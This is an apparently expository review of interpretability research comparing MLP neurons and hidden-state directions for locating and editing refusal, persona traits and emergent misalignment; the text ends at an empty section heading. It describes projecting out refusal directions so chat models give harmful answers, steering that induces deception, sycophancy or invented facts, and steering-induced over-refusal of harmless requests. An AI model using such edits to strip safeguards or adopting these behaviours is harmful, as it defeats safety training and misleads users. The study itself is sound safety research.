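# Locating and editing safety-relevant behaviour in language models: neurons versus hidden-state directions

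## Neurons, hidden states and the ways of editing them

Large language models refuse some requests and grant others. They sometimes state falsehoods fluently, sometimes deceive, and sometimes remark in their written reasoning that they are probably being tested. All of these behaviours result from arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which numbers produce which behaviour. When a behaviour matters for safety, researchers usually want to find the part of the model responsible and change it without damaging anything else. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 papers on such work and divides it into two stages, localising a component and then intervening on it.

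Researchers disagree about where in a model to look for safety-relevant behaviour. Some study single neurons, of which even a small modern model has hundreds of thousands. Others study directions, which are patterns spread over the model's whole internal state. A third group finds that safety has no separate location, because the components that matter for refusal are also used for ordinary tasks. Judging between these views is hard without knowing what a neuron and a direction are, and how far editing one also edits the other.

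### How a layer adds to the hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token. That vector is the hidden state, which many papers call the residual stream. Its entries, the hidden-state coordinates, number in the hundreds for small models and in the thousands or more for large ones. The hidden state starts as a vector looked up in a table and then passes through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an output from it and adds that output on:

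x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

These equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Because the blocks only add to the hidden state, its value at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and all the earlier outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made this point central to the field. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single component contributed to the sum.

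The MLP's output breaks down further. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) described the block as a store of key and value vectors: the better the input matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the block adds. Many current models use a gated version, which Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, write as a sum over neurons:

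MLP(x) = Σ aⱼwⱼ, with aⱼ = σ(gⱼ·x) × (uⱼ·x)

An MLP neuron is one coordinate j of the MLP's intermediate layer. In a gated model, its activation on input x is the number aⱼ = σ(gⱼ · x)(uⱼ · x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and gⱼ and uⱼ are row j of the gate and up projection matrices. The model then adds aⱼwⱼ to the hidden state, where wⱼ, the neuron's write vector, is row j of the down projection matrix. The write vector is fixed after training, so only the activation depends on the text. The activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its write vector.

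A direction is a unit vector r in the space of hidden states that researchers take to represent a concept or behaviour. It is usually a weighted mix of all the coordinates. The dot product x·r measures the component of a hidden state x along r. The most common way to find a direction is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, average the hidden states over each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one.

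### What papers call a neuron

The word "neuron" has no settled meaning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* that it can refer to a single dimension of any activation, and they use it for a single dimension of the MLP activation before the down projection. From here on, "neuron" without qualification has this narrower meaning.

Other papers define a neuron differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, call any single row or column of a parameter matrix a neuron, including in attention matrices. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) also includes attention neurons, but defines them as columns of an attention head's output matrix. *SafeNexus* (2026) defines a neuron as a row of the up or gate projection. This is close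 to the default meaning, except that one MLP neuron corresponds to a row in each. *NeST* (2026) defines a neuron as an output dimension of a feed-forward matrix, which is an MLP coordinate if the matrix is an up projection and a hidden-state coordinate if it is a down projection.

The largest difference is between MLP neurons and hidden-state coordinates. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses "neuron" for any single dimension of a hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it.

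Results depend partly on which components a study counts as neurons. Zhao and colleagues found that 77% of the safety neurons in Llama2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, belong to attention. Chen and colleagues could not have found that, since they looked only at MLPs. A claim that some behaviour depends on "one per cent of neurons" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which components were counted.

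### Three kinds of edit

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. For a neuron, the experimenter sets the activation to zero or to its average over a body of text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that using zero, though simpler, can put the model into states it never reaches in normal use. To suppress a model's remarks about being tested, Feng and colleagues fix each chosen neuron at its average over the reasoning passages without such remarks. This keeps the neuron's usual contribution and removes only the excess. For a direction r, ablation replaces the hidden state x with x − (x·r)r, which removes its component along r.

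Steering changes activations while the model runs, most often by adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state of every token. Arora and colleagues steer neurons instead, multiplying the activations of a chosen set by a constant α. Setting α = 0 ablates the set, and α = 2 doubles its contribution.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The survey by Zhang and colleagues illustrates it with a sentence that places the Space Needle in Seattle. Researchers first add noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". They then restore the original activations, one position and layer at a time, and see which restorations bring the answer back. Mueller and colleagues stress an advantage of copying from a real run, which is that the component only takes values it would actually take on some input.

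The Seattle experiment needs a single next token to score, but refusal unfolds over a whole reply, so Chen and colleagues patch activations continuously from one model into another. At every step, they run a safety-trained model on the text so far and save the activations of the selected neurons. They then insert those activations into a model without safety training, have it generate one token, append that token to the text, and repeat.

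### Every neuron edit is also a move along a direction

All the neuron edits above have the same form. They change neuron j's activation from a to some other value a′, and the layer's output changes by

(a′ − a)wⱼ

Changing a neuron's activation shifts the hidden state along that neuron's write vector. Edits to several neurons add up to one combined shift, so later layers receive any neuron edit as a shift of the hidden state. Ignoring normalisation, adding c times a direction r to the hidden state changes each later neuron's gate input by c(gⱼ·r) and its up input by c(uⱼ·r), where gⱼ and uⱼ are the neuron's gate and up weights. A direction edit therefore also changes the activations of any later neuron whose input weights are not orthogonal to r.

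A toy layer with two hidden-state coordinates and three neurons shows what differs in practice. Let the write vectors be w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and w₃ = (0, 1), and let the activations on some token be 2, 1 and 0.5. The layer adds

2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) + 0.5(0, 1) = (2.6, 1.3)

Suppose that r = (0.8, 0.6) represents refusal. The output's component along r is 2.6 × 0.8 + 1.3 × 0.6 = 2.86, of which neuron 1 supplies 1.60, neuron 2 supplies 0.96 and neuron 3 supplies 0.30. Projecting out r removes all 2.86 and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. Ablating neuron 2 removes 0.96 along r, but it also shifts the output by 0.28 at right angles to r, because w₂ does not point exactly along r. Only an experiment can show whether that 0.28 shift is an unwanted side effect or part of what the neuron contributes to refusal.

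Even this small example has two candidates for "the refusal neuron". Neuron 2 has the write vector closest to r, but neuron 1 contributes more because it is more active. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) scores each neuron by its contribution, multiplying its activation by its write vector and projecting the result onto the refusal direction. This method would rank neuron 1 first, whereas ranking by write vectors alone would put neuron 2 first.

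On a second token, neuron 2 is inactive and the other two neurons behave as before, so the layer's output is (2, 0.5). The table shows the output after each edit, split into its component along r and its component along the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8).

| Edit | Token 1, along r | Token 1, across r | Token 2, along r | Token 2, across r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.86 | −0.52 | 1.90 | −0.80 |
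| Project out r | 0 | −0.52 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Subtract 2.86r from every token | 0 | −0.52 | −0.96 | −0.80 |
| Set neuron 2 to zero | 1.90 | −0.80 | 1.90 | −0.80 |
| Set neuron 2 to zero, restore the part along r | 2.86 | −0.80 | 1.90 | −0.80 |

Setting the neuron to zero does nothing on the second token. Fixing it at its average is less selective, because that also raises the activation on tokens where the neuron was silent. Subtracting a constant vector changes both tokens, and because the vector is sized for the first token, it overshoots on the second. Projection adjusts the size of the change to each token, but it changes every hidden state that has a component along r. In the hybrid edit in the last row, Feng and colleagues edit the neurons and then cancel any part of the resulting change that lies along the refusal direction, to separate two effects of the same neurons.

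The toy example makes projection look better in one respect than it would in a real model, where projecting r out of the hidden state also removes whatever attention and all the earlier layers have added along r. A neuron edit removes only that neuron's contribution. If refusal reaches the hidden state by many routes, projection removes all their contributions at that point, while a neuron edit may miss most of them.

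Finding one set of neurons that controls a behaviour does not show that it is the only such set. In the toy example, w₂ = 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₃, so lowering neuron 1 from 2 to 1.4 and neuron 3 from 0.5 to −0.3 has exactly the same effect on the first token as zeroing neuron 2. Three vectors in two dimensions always allow this sort of substitution. Real layers allow far more of it, since Elhage and colleagues estimate that a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has coordinates. With d coordinates and 4d neurons, at least 3d independent combinations of activation changes leave the hidden state unchanged. An experimenter who only sets neurons to zero or to their averages has much less freedom, so two different sets will more often produce similar changes to the hidden state than identical ones.

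### Superposition and privileged bases

The usual reason given for not looking for a single neuron that means "refuse" is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks that compress a list of artificial features into a shorter vector and then try to reconstruct the list. When many features were active at once, the network kept only the most important ones, as many as the vector had dimensions, but when each feature was rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

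"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with an example that packs five features into two dimensions. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, each of its two neighbours gets a false reading of about 0.31. Adding a small negative offset and then setting negative values to zero removes the false readings. This works as long as few features are active at the same time.

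If language models do the same, a typical neuron will respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, and editing it will disturb them all. Editing a direction can have side effects too. Projecting out one of the five directions shortens its two neighbours by about 5% and the two farther round by about 41%. The 2022 paper says it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

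Even with superposition, an architecture can single out one coordinate system, called a privileged basis. MLP activations have one because the nonlinearity σ acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the activations before σ changes what the layer computes. The hidden state has none in theory, because one could rotate it and counter-rotate every matrix that touches it without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for axes of a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues found a large difference in practice when they looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Sets of MLP activation coordinates were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates, which are in the hidden state's space.

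Trained models depart slightly from the theory. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that their hidden-state coordinates are not arbitrary. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales updates coordinate by coordinate, and rules out layer normalisation and rounding error. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect in 12 models, using the word "neurons" for these coordinates. They matched each coordinate of one model to its best-correlated coordinate in another, then repeated the matching after rotating the coordinates at random. The rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models, so a hidden-state coordinate does carry slightly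 more meaning than a random direction. The case for editing these coordinates one at a time is therefore much weaker than the case for editing MLP neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network meant to undo superposition. It rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and its training penalises both reconstruction error and the total activity of the features. According to a survey by Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary for hidden states commonly has 16 to 128 times as many features as there are coordinates. Apart from a constant term, the reconstruction is a sum of activations times fixed vectors, so an SAE feature has the same algebra as a neuron and also acts only on the tokens where it is active. Unlike a neuron, it is learned after the model has been trained, and the original model does not compute with it. The survey also reports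 that some features never activate, broad features crowd out specific ones, training takes a lot of compute, and the reconstruction is imperfect, so substituting it for the original activation can itself change what the model does.

Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features were no better than neurons at isolating the variables a model uses in simple tasks, where "neurons" meant coordinates of hidden vectors. Arora and colleagues found sets of neurons as sparse as sets of SAE features, but they used "neurons" to mean MLP activations.

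### Controls

If an edit to 5,000 neurons lowers the refusal rate, damaging any other 5,000 might do the same. Localisation is the stronger claim that these units *and not others* carry the behaviour. The standard test is a matched random control, which applies the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen units with the same distribution across layers. Chen and colleagues match both number and distribution. Feng and colleagues do too, and they draw their random neurons from outside the 50,000 that best distinguish test-related passages from the rest. Zhao and colleagues report matching only the number, which is a weaker control if some layers are more fragile than others.

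Even a control that uses the same number of random neurons from the same layers does not necessarily match how far the edit moves the hidden state. Changing neuron j's activation from a to a′ moves the hidden state by (a′ − a)wⱼ. Researchers often select neurons because their activations change a great deal between two conditions. Random neurons change less, so the same edit moves the hidden state a shorter distance. This may explain some of the contrast between selected and random neurons.

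Work on circuits, meaning sets of components that together carry out a task, adds two tests. Arora and colleagues first keep the chosen units and set all the others to their average values. If the behaviour survives, the set is faithful. They then ablate the set and leave the other units alone. If the behaviour disappears, the set is complete. A set can pass the first test and fail the second when the model has another way to produce the same output. This is a real possibility because many different sets of neurons can produce the same change.

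### Scoring refusal and damage

Every result about refusal depends on the method used to classify replies as refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three options: keyword matching, small trained classifiers, and general-purpose language models used as judges. Keyword matching requires the least computation. *INSEP* (2026) describes a typical version, which searches the first 150 characters of the reply for 23 strings such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry".

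Keyword lists for detecting refusals vary in accuracy. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) checked one against human labels on 50 replies to harmful instructions. The list never mistook an answer for a refusal, but it caught only 36% of the actual refusals. Its overall accuracy was 68%, against 86% for a safety classifier built on Llama. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested string matching on replies to 450 prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. String matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of replies, and the classifier WildGuard agreed on 96.3%. Fifty replies is a small sample, so the 36% deserves less weight than the 90.0%. Missed refusals are still worrying, because if an edit leads a model to decline in unfamiliar words, a keyword list counts the reply as an answer and the edit looks more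 effective than it is.

Lists can also fail in the opposite direction, when a model apologises and then supplies what the user asked for. Under the written criteria in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), this is compliance, and a vague deflection with no content is refusal. Even careful judges follow different rules. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, partial help counts as compliance on SorryBench, while on AgentHarm a single refusing message makes the whole multi-step run a refusal. Refusal rates from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

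*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends string matching against keyword lists as a measure of over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. A safety classifier such as LlamaGuard-3 judges whether content is harmful, which does not show whether a model refused a harmless request. On fine-tuned Gemma models, LlamaGuard-3 usually reported less over-refusal than string matching did. On the base model, which has not learned the stock refusal phrases, it reported more (3.2% versus 0.4%). The comparison had no human labels, so it does not establish which method is right. The same reversal could occur after refusal is edited, because an edit can also remove the stock phrases.

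A low refusal rate can also mean that the edit broke the model, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases. *INSEP* therefore asks its judge two more yes-or-no questions: whether the reply is coherent and whether it directly attempts the request. It uses a separate classifier to assess harmfulness. Chen and colleagues measure safety with a cost model, a network trained to score each reply, with lower scores meaning safer replies. These scores capture gradual changes, but a better average does not show how many replies were refusals.

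Zhao and colleagues test for damage to general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice examination across many school and university subjects, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text. Such tests detect broad damage but can easily miss entanglement, where editing one behaviour changes another. For example, a model might keep its MMLU score but become more likely to deceive or begin to refuse harmless questions, and only a test aimed at that behaviour would show the change.

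## The case for directions in the hidden state

Researchers who edit directions start from superposition, the idea that a model spreads a concept such as "this request is harmful" over many shared neurons. If so, the neurons' contributions combine in the hidden state. A behaviour should therefore be visible there as a whole, and one change there should affect every later component that uses it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the picture that interpretability researchers work with, in which directions that represent concepts organise the space of hidden states, and a hidden state's position along a direction reflects how salient that concept is for the current token.

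On this view, an observer can read the component x·r to tell whether a behaviour is present or about to occur. The view also includes a claim about writing, that changing x·r changes what the model does. A direction could satisfy one claim and fail the other. For example, x·r could predict a behaviour without causing it, as a barometer does with rain.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave the writing claim its best-known support. They computed the difference in means between a set H of harmful instructions and a set B of harmless ones, where x(p) is the hidden state for prompt p:

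r = (1/|H|) Σ x(p) over H − (1/|B|) Σ x(p) over B

The length of r is the distance between the two averages, so the edit x′ = x + r moves the average harmless prompt onto the average harmful one. Adding r tests whether the direction is enough to produce refusal, and projecting it out tests whether the model can refuse without it.

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Projecting out r lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. The team checked the answers with a safety classifier as well as a keyword list, so they could tell that the models were giving unsafe answers and not just omitting stock refusal phrases. When the team added r and gave the models 100 harmless instructions, the models began refusing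 them. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

For each model, the team computed many candidate vectors and kept the one that did best in both tests on a validation set. The final test prompts were separate, so this selection does not explain the effect. However, the finding is about the best difference in means, and an arbitrary one may do much worse.

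Because r comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, it could mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and others separated the two in a 2025 paper (not the one on safety neurons). They took a harmfulness direction from the instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens that follow it, and found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal survives. The danger Gemma invented in the yoga reply is what one would expect if r contains some of each.

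Erasing r did not always end refusal, either. Without a system prompt, Llama-2 7B with r erased gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. With its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, it did so for only 22.6%. The figures for Qwen 7B were 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with its default one. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the prompt fully explains the difference.

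### Cones of directions

More than one direction can pass both tests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for others using gradient descent instead of averaging hidden states. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and projecting it out had to make the model answer prompts it used to refuse while leaving its replies to harmless prompts alone. The directions they found had fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, projecting out the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 61.1 to 52.8, while projecting out the direction found by search lowered it to 56.7.

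The team then searched for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone of dimension N is the set of all sums

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where the bᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to one another and every direction in the set must have both properties. Negative coefficients are not allowed, since a negative multiple of a refusal direction would work against refusal. To test a cone, the team drew 256 directions from it at random and projected out each in turn. Every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions. The boundary is soft, though. As the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened sooner in small models than in large ones.

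Removing any single direction in a good cone suppresses much of the refusal, which is odd given the cone's geometry. The edges are at right angles to each other, so projecting out one leaves the others untouched. In a five-dimensional cone, the central direction has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each edge, so projecting it out leaves each edge direction with √(1 − 1/5), or about 89%, of its length. If each edge were a separate mechanism able to produce refusal by itself, removing one should leave the rest working.

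Later layers resolve the puzzle, at least in part. For orthogonal unit vectors r and v, projecting out v preserves the component along r:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x

Projecting out a direction leaves orthogonal components unchanged at the point of the edit, but it can change them later in the network. Let v = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), let the hidden state be (1, 0), and suppose that a later neuron reads the component along v and writes the same amount along r. Without the edit, the state becomes (1, 1). If an experimenter projects out v first, the neuron reads zero and writes nothing, so the state stays at (0, 0). The edit has changed the final component along r from 1 to 0, even though r and v are orthogonal.

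Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in practice after finding a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference in means. When they projected out either direction on 128 harmful instructions, the other weakened in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that projecting out either direction leave the hidden state's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer.

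When they built this requirement into the search, they still found several refusal directions that were independent of the difference in means and of each other. All had clearly more effect than a random vector, although directions found later had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, projecting out four of them together suppressed more refusal than projecting out the difference in means. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers did not produce this improvement.

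That is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but the search had a built-in bias. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction to reproduce the same target replies, which they had generated by editing the difference-in-means direction. The search could therefore find only directions that produce the same kinds of refusal and compliance as that one. They name the shared targets as a limitation and add that they cannot rule out other regions that also control refusal.

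### Reasoning models and faster searches

Gradient search is slow, especially on reasoning models, whose chains of thought can be thousands of tokens long. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, fits a classifier to the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts and takes the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. This takes seconds on a laptop, while the cone search takes hours.

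The results suggest that a single direction accounts for less of refusal in larger reasoning models. Projecting out the difference in means raised the share of harmful requests that the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 answered harmfully from 20% to 80%. After the same edit, the share was 51% for the 4B model, 7% for the 8B model and 6% for the 14B model. Projecting out three of the new directions raised the 8B model's share to 62%, but projecting out even five raised the 14B model's share only to 19%. Removing up to ten random directions from these two models changed nothing.

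Size alone cannot explain the weaker effect in Qwen 3 8B, because Arditi and colleagues saw strong effects at 72 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 7B, an older model of nearly the same size that had no reasoning training, gave harmful answers to 65% of requests after one direction was removed. Some change between the two generations, perhaps the training on long chains of thought, seems to have made refusal more robust to the loss of any one direction.

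Winninger's extra directions pass only one of the two tests. When added to harmless prompts in Qwen 3 8B, the leading direction induced refusal. The second did so on some prompts but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the third, fourth and fifth had little or no effect. Winninger suspects an implementation mistake or a misunderstanding of the geometry. It may also be that these directions support refusal only when the leading one is present, which would also explain why removing the others while keeping the leading direction had much less effect.

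### Many directions, one trade-off

All of these experiments treat refusal as a single behaviour. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues divided it into 11 categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Some concern safety, such as requests for help with crime. Others concern requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, and one covers harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each category. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal.

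Yet steering with these different directions had nearly the same effect. The team built a test set of 200 prompts on which the unedited model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the benign ones. In Gemma 2 9B, adding any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on harmful requests and 93–100% on benign ones. Overall accuracy stayed at about 50%, so the model refused more often but got no better at choosing which requests to refuse.

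The wording of the replies varied with the direction. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that it is not human, and the direction from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. The refusal rates agree partly because of a ceiling effect, since any two directions that make a model refuse everything have the same rate. But when the team steered more weakly, refusals of harmful and benign requests still rose together, though slightly more slowly with the directions from non-safety categories.

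Projection gave less uniform results. In each of three models, at least eight of the 11 directions reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals on a pool containing all types of request. A direction computed from a mixture of all the categories reversed between 70% and 87%. One possible explanation, based on SAE features, is that the categories share a core of features, each adds some of its own, and each category's direction is a different blend of these features.

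If several directions can each trigger refusal on their own, adding any one of them is enough to cause a refusal, but preventing refusal requires removing them all. Adding and removing the same direction can therefore give different results. "A single direction" would then be a fair description of how refusal can be induced, but a poor one of how the model stores it. This is unlikely to be the full account, because removing Winninger's secondary directions helps prevent refusal, while adding them does little.

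### Character traits

The same method works for traits that are harder to define than refusal. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarises a paper by Runjin Chen and others, who automated the procedure. Given a trait's name and description, their pipeline writes some prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, then takes the difference between the mean hidden states for responses with and without the trait. They focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and the tendency to hallucinate, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding the evil vector led the models to talk about unethical acts, and adding the hallucination vector led them to make up facts.

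*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same prompt-writing method to map 240 traits, from "speculative" to "acerbic". Anthropic links the behaviour of a typical helpful assistant to one direction in the wider space of personas that the paper explored.

Trait vectors overlap, but the angle between two of them is a poor predictor of how much steering one trait will change the other. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" correlate at 0.60. Steering towards nervousness also made the model more careless, but this effect was only 18% as large as the effect on nervousness.

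The first proposed use is monitoring. Anthropic reports that the component along a trait vector, measured before the model starts to reply, predicts whether the reply will show the trait. The system prompts in the test ranged from discouraging the trait to demanding it, which made prediction easier than it would be in deployment. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, as the original paper also acknowledges, that the correlations come mostly from differences between types of prompt and shrink once the type of prompt is held constant. The vector may therefore mainly detect instructions to show a trait, which is less useful than predicting a harmful trait that nobody asked for.

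Researchers can also use the vectors to predict how training data will change a model. From a large collection of real conversations, they selected examples that strongly activated a trait vector and trained models on them. Those models showed more of the trait than models trained on random examples, even after a language model had filtered out responses that openly displayed it. Some of the selected examples looked innocent. Requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and replies to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

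Steering against a trait after training reduced it but also lowered scores on MMLU. Steering towards the trait during training worked better, with little or no loss on MMLU. As a simplification, suppose fitting the training data requires the hidden state to shift by c along the trait vector. If the experimenter supplies a shift of s during training, the weights have to learn only the remaining c − s. The model keeps only this smaller shift when steering stops after training.

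By the same arithmetic, steering away from a trait during training should backfire, because the weights would have to learn c + s. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), whose experiment Nadaf describes, found this in a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering away from a misaligned persona during training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of equal length lowered it.

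### Emergent misalignment

Persona directions matter most for safety in the study of emergent misalignment, which Betley and others reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Soligo and others later found that models misaligned by different datasets had shifted along nearly the same direction. As Nadaf recounts, projecting that direction out of one such model at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and projecting the same direction out of two others removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

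These researchers found the direction by comparing misaligned models with the original, so fine-tuning could have created it. To check whether the direction existed beforehand, Nadaf had an untouched model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, read the same text twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in hidden states reflects what the prompt said about the writer.

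Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept a four-dimensional subspace for each. On average, two of these subspaces shared 0.513 of their squared length, compared with the 0.0008 expected for random subspaces. About 82% of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace built from differences in writing style.

Nadaf then ran both causal tests, using the subspace fixed in advance. Projecting it out throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of equal dimension left the rate at 27.5%. When the subspace was added to the original model, which had received no harmful training, the rate of misaligned answers rose with the amount added, reaching 45.4%, while adding a random vector of equal length produced none.

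Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. The random subspace had the same dimension as the persona subspace but probably carried much less of the hidden state, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for that. Projection also reduced the score for the narrow behaviour that the fine-tune was meant to teach from 0.902 to 0, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, rather than misalignment in particular. All the measurements come from one model that had already received safety training, so they do not show whether the subspace dates from pretraining.

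Timing also made a large difference. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of an already misaligned model, misalignment fell by only 36% (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Removing Soligo's direction eliminated far more, but that direction came from a misaligned model, and the two studies used different models and questions. One explanation is that fine-tuning starts from the existing persona subspace and then adds routes outside it. Nadaf also edited a misaligned model's weights to stop them writing to the subspace. The same dose as before brought the misaligned behaviour back, and about 97% of the newly measured persona directions lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

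### Does a direction that detects a behaviour also cause it?

For refusal and persona traits, researchers mostly used the same vector to detect a behaviour and to change it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested the two uses separately. They looked for directions representing deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared the difference in means with logistic regression, which learns the direction that best separates two sets of examples.

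The direction that best detects a behaviour may be a poor one for controlling it. Suppose a behaviour adds b to the first coordinate of the hidden state, and some irrelevant variation adds n to both coordinates, giving (b + n, n). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers b exactly, so a classifier will learn the direction (1, −1). The difference in means lies along (1, 0), because n averages out. This direction is a worse detector, since projecting onto it gives b + n, but it is better for control because it changes only the coordinate that the behaviour changes. Steering along (1, −1) also changes the second coordinate, which the behaviour does not affect.

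Bajwa and Poesio tested how well directions detect deception and high stakes in new types of text. They measured the chance that a direction scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.722 for deception and 0.774 for high stakes, compared with 0.696 and 0.737 for the best difference-in-means directions.

To measure steering, the researchers showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, asked whether the behaviour was present, and recorded D, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The effect of steering is

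(D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

where D_without and D_with are the averages for unedited transcripts that lack or contain the behaviour. A value of 1 means that steering closed the whole gap. On the new high-stakes conversations, strong steering with the difference in means scored 1.34, against 0.32 for ordinary logistic regression.

For sycophancy, the order reversed. The best detector, scoring 0.879, was a difference in means taken at the last token, and the best steering came from a version of logistic regression that learns which tokens to weight. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this partly to their data. The sycophantic and honest replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final answer, so averaging over the whole reply diluted the signal. They never steered with the last-token direction that detected sycophancy best, so it is unknown whether it would also have steered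 best.

Steering that changed the model's answer to a question about a transcript rarely changed the model's own conduct, which is the more serious problem for the writing claim. The steered model also wrote replies, which another language model rated from 1 to 10 for the target behaviour. On the two new deception sets, no direction moved the average rating by more than 1.4 points. On the new high-stakes conversations, where the difference in means had more than closed the gap in judgement, the rating rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, one steering strength raised the rating on new mathematics questions from about 1 to 9.42 but moved the yes-or-no measure in the opposite direction, and the coherence of the replies dropped to 4.17 out of 10.

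Each of these ratings averages only 24 replies, and the researchers did not check the judge against human raters. They also selected the layers using the difference in means, which gives that method a slight advantage. Every steered example began without the behaviour, so the study measures only how well a direction can induce deception or sycophancy. A safety intervention would usually need to suppress a behaviour the model already shows, which Bajwa and Poesio leave to future work.

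## The case for individual neurons

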